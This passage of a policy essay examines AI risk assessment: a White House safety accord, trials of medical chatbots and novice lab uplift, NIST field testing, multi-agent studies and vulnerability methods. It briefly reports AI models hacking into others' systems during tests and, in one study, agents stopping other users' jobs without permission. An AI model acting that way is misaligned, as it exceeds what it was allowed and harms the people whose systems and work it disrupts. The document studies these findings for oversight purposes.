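The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) also relies mostly on controls inside the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in September to four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and put a committee of independent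 board members in charge of overseeing the other three layers.

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has now promised to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. All of these commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

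Under one clause of the accord, the companies should make sure that their models don't hack into or enter other people's technical systems in unintended ways, as models from several of the signatories had done during tests. An auditor would check whether a company's controls prevent such intrusions, but would not assess whether the owner of the other system could detect one and recover.

The December meeting also produced a small example of divided work. Some AI companies had recently made discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters story. The companies had found out what AI could do, and the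 government judged what that meant for systems in use. The accord did not require this, and assessing a few discoveries is much easier to organise than continually studying every waterworks.

### Who pays for the repairs

A council that receives a developer's warning might reasonably ask why it should be responsible for the repairs. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to talk of resilience in general, which they say can make a technology seem inevitable and shift responsibility to the people who then have to adjust to it. They note that technology companies have used the word "resilience" both to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation.

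The objection has merit even when the repairs are worth making. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack on town B rises from 0.05 to 0.1 after a certain model is released. The town could cut its exposure from 0.6 to 0.1 by taking its controls off the internet, at a hypothetical cost of €400,000 a year.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the work | €300,000 | €600,000 |
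| Expected loss with the work | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Expected loss plus the cost of the work | €450,000 | €500,000 |

Before the release, the work would have cost more than it saved. Afterwards the council should do it, because it costs €500,000 and saves €600,000. An assessor who looked only at the town would correctly report that the council had made a good decision, even though the town is still €200,000 a year worse off than before the release and the developer pays nothing.

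Simons and colleagues answer partly by going back to what social scientists mean by resilience, which includes changing institutions as well as enduring shocks. A company could still use the word as an excuse. More usefully, they also adapt a framework for rating how well countries could cope with AI, using it to ask what a company adds to other people's resilience or takes away from it. A company that sells AI agents to operators of critical infrastructure makes society depend on those agents, but it can also provide tools that detect failures, help its customers respond to incidents and restrict the most dangerous uses. On this view, the company remains answerable for the surroundings it helps to create, even if somebody else assesses them.

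The utility can also assess its own controls while the developer pays for some of the work through a levy, an insurance scheme or liability for damage. Bengio and colleagues mention liability, insurance, tax credits and public purchasing among the ways governments could shift these costs. It is hard to decide how much each developer owes. In the example, one model doubled the chance of an attack, but in reality several models would contribute, and the town might never learn which of them an attacker had used.

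Sweden's responsibility principle determines who acts in a crisis, but not who caused it. That omission matters little for a storm, but a good deal when a company creates the danger and earns money from it. Dividing the work is therefore fair only if somebody also decides how to divide the costs, and if the developer can't treat a warning to the utilities as permission to go ahead.

### The gap between two assessments

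Dividing the work could also leave gaps that are hard to see in either side's assessment alone. A developer might set its capability threshold assuming that most utilities can run their pumps by hand. The utilities might have stopped training staff to do so because they assumed that AI companies block attacks of this kind.

Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, sees a similar gap in the AI Act. The Act's duties fall mainly on the companies that provide AI. Organisations that use a high-risk system have some duties too, but these are mostly procedural, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight. The Act doesn't systematically test whether an organisation can manage the risks. A multinational with its own lawyers and auditors falls into the same risk class as a small recruitment firm that has bought a tool off the shelf. Terren wrote before the Code of Practice appeared, but only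 developers sign the Code, so his criticism of how the Act treats organisations that use AI still applies.

Some gaps lie between services rather than between a developer and a service. Bengio and colleagues recount that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An airport operator that had analysed only its runways and terminals would have concluded that it was ready. Hassel points out that infrastructure systems increasingly depend on one another, so such cases may become more common.

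Sweden partly remedies this by giving public bodies a duty towards a whole area. A municipality is responsible for its own services and must also promote coordination among everyone who would be involved in a crisis in its area. The county administrative board has a similar task for the county. For AI, the nearest candidate for this role in Europe is the AI Office, but it doesn't supervise waterworks. It receives developers' reports on their models and on serious incidents, and according to the European Commission it chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep their use of the Code consistent. Under the White House Accord, the highest body that reviews the findings is a committee of the company's own board.

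A list of assumptions like the one Barnett and Thiergart propose could close part of the gap if a specific body were responsible for checking each assumption. For "most water utilities can run their pumps by hand", that body might be the national authority for drinking water. It would check the claim by a set date and report any change to the AI Office. It should report only the share of utilities that can't run their pumps by hand, since a list of their names would be useful to an attacker. The share is enough for a developer to see that its threshold is in the wrong place.

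But four years between plans would be far too long for this. If AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, as the British government assessed, they double twelve times in one Swedish term of office. The authority would have to check again whenever a developer found a marked change in its models' capabilities, and the developer would have to tell the authority before release. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage companies to give defenders early access to new models. A few weeks' notice might give town B time to unplug its controls, but not to build a second reservoir.

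## Do tests of a model predict what happens when people use it?

A developer can warn town B about a new model only if tests show what an attacker could do with the model. People who would keep evaluations on the model need those tests to predict real use, or at least to overestimate the danger rather than underestimate it. People who would include the surroundings doubt that the tests do either. The question remains even if different people assess the model and its surroundings, because a careful estimate of the town's exposure is of little use when multiplied by a wrong estimate of the threat.

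Several research groups have compared models working alone with the same models working with people or in teams. The differences are often large, but not always in the same direction.

### Asking a chatbot about a headache

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do when they fall ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. The three agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a good answer might name.

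The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. People in the fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
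|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the level of care about as well as chatbot users did, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. This comparison is fairer than the one in the table, because an answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, and a model can easily list several.

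The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out details. Users then had to choose from about two suggestions per conversation, a third of which were right. At most about half of the users who had seen a relevant condition included one in their answer. The advice also depended on how users worded their messages. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

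Bean and colleagues then checked whether two tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. First, they scored the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to real people's scores. OpenAI's mental health tests involve newer models and different conversations, but this result is a reason to check their simulated users against real people too.

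The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its percentages don't describe current models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether their users would benefit. The participants also read a description of someone else's symptoms, whereas real patients have to work out what to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that ready-made cases skip this step, which doctors handle by taking a history. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis after the referral letter and history agreed with the final one in 66 cases. Real patients might therefore get less from a chatbot than Bean's participants did, or they might get more, since people probably try harder when they are ill themselves.

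Some later studies tested newer models but used different designs. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about respiratory problems, and GPT-5.5 did best. All three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. No patients took part, and the paper says its results do not show that patients can safely use the models without supervision.

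A test of the model alone can also understate how well it performs. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested several models on medical cases presented both as exam questions, where the model had to choose from fixed answers, and as ordinary messages such as a patient might write. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right level of care in 56.5% of cases in the exam format and 71.2% in the message format. GPT-5.2 did so in 64.1% and 68.2%. An evaluator who used only the exam format would have reported some failures that the format caused.

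Google has gone further and tested a chatbot with real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and had funding from Google's parent company. It also tested a chatbot with a doctor watching, which is a different deployed system from a chatbot that someone uses alone on their phone.

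### Novices in a laboratory

If users can't get a medical chatbot to give them the information it gives in exams, it will help them less than its exam results suggest, and an ill person will be more likely to stay at home instead of getting care. The same difficulty makes a model less dangerous when someone tries to use it to do harm.

Developers worry about such people most in biology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use that ability to do laboratory work.

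Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial to find out, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were among the best available in summer 2025 and ran without safety classifiers.

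Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was on a task that 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

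AI helped novices much more in computer-based tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on a set of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. An evaluator with only this result would have expected a larger gain in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found. They suggest that beginners, unlike the experts who write benchmark questions, may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

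The laboratory trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline figures suggest. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Those forecasts are a problem for proposals to replace model tests with estimates of risk, because such estimates rely on the same kind of judgement, and the forecasters predicted a success rate for the AI group that was five times the real figure.

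Models and their users have also improved since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. In *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (published by GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI), one of the people who helped run the trial writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them. The essay says that long trials don't fit companies' model release schedules, and proposes running one about every six months to check the benchmarks. It also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

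This evidence doesn't much weaken the case for testing the model alone, at least for misuse. A developer can treat the model's own score as an upper bound on what a beginner could get from it, and overestimating the danger may not change the decision. In the earlier pump controller example, the model added 0.05 to the yearly chance of a successful attack, and the limit was 0.01. If only a third of attackers could get the model to help them, it would still add about 0.017, and the developer would still need safeguards. The model would pass only if at most one attacker in five could get its help.

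The ceiling also gets closer to real use as models do more of the work themselves. A beginner in a laboratory has to carry out each step by hand, but an AI agent could attack the pump controller even if its user didn't understand the instructions. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about cyberattacks.

### Three scores for the same application

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to measure directly how scripted tests differ from ordinary use. Its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) aims to observe what happens when people use AI "under controlled real-world conditions", in the words of NIST's programme document. In the pilot, which NIST (2025) reported in November of that year, evaluators gave each application a fixed set of prompts, had red teamers try to break its rules, and asked ordinary testers to use it for a task.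 NIST published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

| Task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Discussing a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel and television applications looked riskier when people used them than when evaluators ran the fixed prompts, while the meal planner looked much less risky. Part of the difference could have come from the method, because the field score includes the testers' own opinions and the fixed-prompt score does not. But the pattern is the same when only trained annotators' labels are counted, with the travel application rising from 0.72 to 3.06 and the meal planner falling from 6.30 to 3.56.

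The meal planner's prompts may explain its result. The only eight prompts asked for barbecue recipes that would suit a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease, among others. Field testers chose their own requirements, and perhaps most were easier to meet. If so, the fixed prompts were a reasonable test of what could go wrong but a poor guide to how often it would. In NIST's examples, each application's overall score equals the highest of its three scores, which is a cautious way to combine them.

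The pilot used only a handful of prompts and one application per task, too few to show which direction is more common. The tasks were deliberately harmless, with television spoilers, for instance, standing in for private or dangerous information. The field test ended with a questionnaire in which testers said how likely they were to cook the meal, but the score doesn't depend on whether anyone cooked it and fell ill. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations, so other organisations can now try the method on applications that matter more.

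### Nobody checks the whole program

When harm comes from how several agents work together, it can be worse than one would expect from the model's score. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same model, using five Anthropic models from Claude Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which patients in intensive care to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tried each program on 100 patient records, 28 of which were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of the cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. If the program treats n of the 100 patients, the average cost in dollars is

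c(n) = (4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n

so a program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients and catch half of the cases. Catching 27 of them, as the safety goal requires, costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

A single agent wrote the whole program, or a team did, with a manager agent splitting the work into eight pieces and giving each to a different coding agent. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's, so the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

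A second task, in which agents recommended news articles and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation, reversed part of this pattern. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. On ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap and most of the newer models showed a smaller one. An evaluator therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from a single agent's behaviour, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

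Srinivasan and colleagues think much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Each agent finished its own piece, and often no agent ran the complete program on real data or tried to fix the harm it found. The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent did these things. After they adjusted for this, the single agent's advantage over the team, averaged across the models, shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

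Leveson would recognise this as an accident in which no component fails. An agent that stays within its assigned task is usually behaving well, and a test of that agent alone would probably reward it.

It helped most when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and one agent became the safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program. A group chat sometimes helped. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

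The researchers chose conflicting goals, which makes a gap easier to see than it would be in most work. The teams' programs also cost less to run, so their trade-off was different as well as more dangerous. All the models came from one company. Still, a hospital that bought such a program would care more about the missed patients than about whether each agent had done its own job.

### When everyone has their own agent

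In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen's *Worse Together* (2026), the agents worked for different people who had to share something. The researchers built 77 scenarios and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario they compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could send one another messages. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 5:

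| What people shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| A deadline for merging code | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic, where patients revealed facts over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

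In a fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked a trip, the single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the team did.

The failures differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models instead stopped or cut back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an evaluator who looked only at the group's total score would have missed that some users had lost their work.

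In the food and travel bookings, an agent had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But the ordering agent had read the message before paying only 47% to 67% of the time. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them without the block fixed 46%.

In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded more often when they could not message each other (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared notes about the patients. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the researchers gave every agent clearer instructions: not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The single agent without those instructions succeeded 84.3% of the time.

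So the problem isn't inherent in having many agents. A clinic can fix much of it if it controls all of the agents, but may not be able to if patients bring agents from different companies. Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared workspaces may not have a leader or common instructions.

These two studies are the best evidence here against testing a model only on its own, but they support a fairly modest extension of that testing. The researchers ran everything in simulation, without access to a real hospital or clinic, and a developer could do the same before a release. The developer would still have to guess which combinations of agents people will set up, and Paliskara and colleagues report that running their scenarios takes a lot of time and computing power.

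### From the patient to the hospital

Most of these experiments don't measure effects beyond the user or a simulated group. In Weidinger and colleagues' terms, they belong to the human interaction layer or to the AI system itself. The clinic scenarios go a little further, because booking an urgent appointment counts as a success only if the patient who lost the slot gets another. But a simulated patient can't get worse while waiting, so the result doesn't show how much harm the delay would do.

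Bean and colleagues note that if chatbots made people overestimate how ill they were, more patients could go to hospitals than the hospitals could treat. Their trial could not test this effect on hospitals. It found no significant sign of overestimation, but they recommend watching for it as more people use chatbots.

A trial of that size could easily miss a change that would matter to a hospital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60,000 people in a county ask a chatbot about their symptoms each month, and that it leads one in a hundred of them to go to the emergency department when they would otherwise have stayed at home. That adds 600 patients a month, or about 20 a day. Bean and colleagues collected only 600 answers per group, so a difference of one percentage point is well within the margin of error. Whether the hospital could cope with 20 more patients a day depends on how many beds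 and nurses it has, which an experiment on the chatbot's users cannot measure.

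## Can wider consequences and response capacity be measured?

A hospital can count its beds and nurses, but the count alone doesn't show how it would cope with 20 more patients a day or a software failure. Emergency planners have worked on this problem for decades, and AI researchers have begun to adapt their methods. Some methods rank a system's weaknesses, while others estimate damage in money, which is much harder to do well.

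### Scoring a bad day at a hospital

Einarsson and Rausand proposed a worksheet that a few knowledgeable people can complete in about an afternoon. According to *Risk & Vulnerability*, the analyst first lists in words the threats to a system, their immediate effects, and the existing resources for dealing with them. The analyst then scores each scenario for likelihood, consequences and resources, and ranks the scenarios by a weighted sum of the scores.

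Suppose a hospital uses an AI triage assistant, which sorts emergency patients by urgency, and the assistant fails for a day. The first step might produce this entry:

- **Threat:** a fault at the outside company that runs the assistant.
- **Immediate effects:** nurses sort patients by hand, queues grow, and someone having a heart attack may wait too long.
- **Resources:** no paper forms, and hardly any nurses who have practised without the assistant. A neighbouring hospital can take a few ambulances.

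For the second step, the hospital compares this scenario with a day-long power cut, for which it has a good generator. The scores below are invented, run from 1 to 4 and are weighted equally.

| | AI assistant fails | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3 | 2 |
| Harm to people | 3 | 4 |
| Harm to the environment | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to business | 2 | 3 |
| Harm to property | 1 | 2 |
| Adequacy of the hospital's own resources | 1 | 4 |
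| Adequacy of outside resources | 2 | 3 |

*Risk & Vulnerability* lists the resource labels from "not available" to "available and fully adequate" but doesn't specify which end gets the high number, and the choice reverses the ranking. If the hospital gives the high number to "fully adequate" and adds up the columns, the power cut scores 19 and the failed assistant 13, because the good generator raises the power cut's total. If 4 means nothing is available, the failed assistant scores 17 and the power cut 15. Only the second method makes sense if a high total is meant to indicate a serious weakness.

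The weights also affect how the two scenarios compare. If the hospital counts harm to people three times, they tie at 23. A total of 17 is a score, not an amount of harm, so nobody can compare it with a legal limit or the cost of a repair.

The worksheet also has no column for how long the disruption lasts, although Einarsson and Rausand treat a long disruption as a sign of vulnerability. An analyst could easily add one, and would need another to record patients crowding the neighbouring hospital, because the method is about whether the system itself survives.

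The results are still useful to the hospital. *Assess the vulnerability of your production system* describes a related method in which the analyst plots the ranked threats on a matrix, then looks for ways to make the worst ones less likely or less harmful. The hospital could print some forms and have its nurses work without the assistant one morning a month. These steps would be cheap enough to take even if the true scores were 15 and 16.

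### Indicators for a whole country

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, try to assess how well a country could withstand the misuse of advanced AI. The assessor chooses a danger and collects indicators in three categories, using public statistics, questionnaires or expert opinion. The result can be a set of scores or a description in words. These are some of the proposed indicators:

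| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services, past attacks on businesses | Hospital beds, infant mortality, population density, extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response, number of security specialists, how widely organisations install software repairs | Medical stockpiles, trained responders, disease surveillance |
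| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders, long-term health planning |

"Vulnerability" here means the background conditions that make a society more prone to harm. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining it as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but thought this would be too hard to apply. They acknowledge that their definition may overlap with coping capacity. For instance, they count hospital beds under vulnerability, though these could also be seen as a means of coping.

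A test of the framework used public data on Australia. The country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but its infant mortality was lower than average. About 30% of its businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyber incident, compared with about 20% across the OECD. Australia ranked in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

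Gandhi and colleagues didn't combine these figures into an overall score. They hadn't defined an ideal level of resilience or collected the same data for other countries, so they couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which can mislead because a country can rank highly even if every country is badly prepared. For example, Australia came second in the world on an index of how countries oversee dangerous biological research, but it scored only 50% and did not require companies to screen DNA orders before sale.

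Some of the indicators are also only rather loosely related to what they are meant to measure. The trial used the number of software developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals. Australia had 1.8 million of them, but most software developers have no experience of restarting equipment such as water pumps. The indicators also did not include how many essential services relied on the same supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from a single supplier, the American security company CrowdStrike, disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, with losses of more than a billion Australian dollars.

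The trial did identify things to improve, including medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the government's own cybersecurity. These suggestions are reasonable and don't depend on an overall score.

Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that developers could use the framework before releasing a model, for example by making it refuse more requests where cyber resilience is low. The evidence from Australia is too weak for that. A national figure would also not show the difference between town A and town B. The framework can be applied to cities as well as countries, but an assessor would need local data, and even national data were often out of date or missing.

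### The same framework for a company

Simons and colleagues adapted the three categories to companies that sell AI agents. They chose 16 indicators, mostly from an existing set of expert recommendations, and tried them on 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched the documents for 306 keywords, read the passages they found, and kept 142 that matched an indicator. They then described what Microsoft had disclosed under each heading but did not score it.

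Simons and colleagues found that the documents covered identity controls for agents, tests of what agents can do, and security products well. Coverage was thinner for commitments that might lose the company money or customers, such as fixed limits on what it would release, an obligation to shut agents down in an emergency, or compensation for people the agents harm. The documents also promoted a move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers", which Simons and colleagues counted as adding to society's vulnerability.

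The passages show that counting matches would have been a poor way to measure wider consequences or response capacity. Risk thresholds had the most matches, at 25, but Microsoft's policy could still allow a model with critical risk to go ahead after further review and safeguards. Remediation had 15 matches, but the word usually referred to fixing a security problem and rarely to helping an injured person.

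Simons and colleagues describe Microsoft's profile as strongest in adaptive capacity. This partly reflects their method, since half of the 16 indicators belong to that category. They also point out that they measured what Microsoft disclosed, so the company may have commitments it hasn't published, and those it has published may not work. They suggest checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone does, a customer could use the indicators to decide what to ask a supplier, but not to predict which supplier's agents will cause less harm.

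### From test scores to expected damage

An estimate in money would be more useful to a regulator with a limit to enforce. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to produce such estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack, among them ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Most of the work came from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their models multiply four factors:

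expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. To estimate the chance of success, they divided an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from the range of estimates many thousands of times, to obtain a range for the total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the full procedure.

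Invented numbers show how small changes accumulate in such a model:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Damage per success | €2 million | €2.5 million |
| Yearly damage | €4 million | €18 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the damage becomes four and a half times as large. A test of the model alone might reveal only the higher chance of success. In Murray and colleagues' own results, all four factors contributed to the increase in risk, and none was consistently the most important. The AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack, compared with having no AI. The estimates were considerably higher still for a system that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. Models have improved a good deal since then,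 so the higher estimates are probably more relevant now.

The weak point is the source of the estimates. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other kinds, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Where they could compare the two, the language models gave similar probabilities to the human experts but often predicted smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The language models also gave narrower ranges, but this is not evidence that they were right, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

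The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is a particular problem for assessing response and recovery, because these models can reflect them only through one of those quantities, the damage per successful attack. A second reservoir would reduce the damage to a town, but a cybersecurity expert estimating damage for a whole class of attacks has no reason to know about the reservoir.

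Errors in the factors also multiply. Suppose the experts are 90% sure, for each of the four factors in the example with AI, that the true value lies between half and double their central estimate. If their errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the 90% range for the total runs from a quarter of the central estimate to four times it, or €4.5 million to €72 million. (This assumes that each factor follows a lognormal distribution, in which half and double are equally far from the middle.) If experts who underestimate one factor tend to underestimate them all, the range could be as wide as €1.1 million to €288 million.

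Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Koessler and colleagues likewise think such estimates are still too unreliable to decide whether to release a model. Murray and colleagues publish the numbers anyway so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. If one expert expects 30 attackers and another expects 300, they at least know that the number of attackers is what they need to research.

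*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how Righetti combined historical studies, forecasts and expert judgement to estimate the damage AI might do through bioterrorism. It also describes a simpler proposal, which is to multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that harm follows from the misuse. Vulnerability analysts study the last of these, but a single probability can't show whether a town would lose its water for an hour or for a month.

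### Following a failure through a town

Engineers can calculate some secondary consequences much more directly, provided that they know how the networks fit together. Hassel developed a way to do this for infrastructure:

1. Draw each network, such as electricity or water, as a set of components and the connections between them.
2. Add a link wherever a component in one network depends on another network, as a water pump depends on a particular power station.
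3. Remove some components, see which others stop working, and repeat until nothing more fails.
4. Add up the consequences.

The analyst can repeat this with different components to find out how quickly the damage grows as more of them fail, and which single failure would do the most harm. The analyst can also remove everything within a small area to find places where one explosion or flood could damage several networks.

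Hassel tried the method on the railway in southern Sweden, which depends on five connected systems. The method could handle a network of that size, but some of the data were fictional and the repair times were rough assumptions. Repair times had a large effect on the results, and in a major incident there may be too few crews to finish repairs in the assumed times. Hassel chose the railway mainly because it had essentially one owner. In an ordinary town, several companies and public bodies would have to share their maps, and they may not want to if the result shows where an attack would do the most damage.

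People's response is harder to include in a calculation, but a town can learn about it from real incidents. After a severe storm in 2007, Hassel held seminars with staff from several departments of one Swedish municipality. They reconstructed who had done what and who had depended on whom. The next step in the method is to suppose different circumstances, such as much colder weather, and work out what would have gone differently. A hospital whose triage assistant had failed for an hour could likewise ask what would have happened if the failure had lasted all day. Memories are unreliable and people may fear blame, so Hassel recommends comparing different people's accounts of the same event.

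### Looking for unsafe decisions

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a procedure based on Leveson's work for finding how a system could become dangerous even if none of its parts breaks. The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst next draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, the instructions they give, and the information they get back, and then asks how each instruction could be unsafe.

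For the hospital, one of the instructions is to stop using the triage assistant and sort patients by hand.

| How the instruction could be unsafe | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The assistant stops, but the nurses continue to follow its last list |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | A manager orders the change at the busiest hour, although the assistant is working |
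| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order comes two hours after the fault, when the waiting room is full |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The nurses return to the assistant before anyone has entered the patients they sorted by hand |

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why each of these might happen. Perhaps the screen looks the same whether or not the list is up to date, or the nurses think the IT department decides when to switch while the IT department leaves it to the nurses. The analyst then turns these reasons into requirements. For example, the screen must show when the list was last updated, and a named nurse on each shift must be able to give the order to switch. The analysis doesn't require a probability, and much of it concerns how people respond after something has gone wrong.

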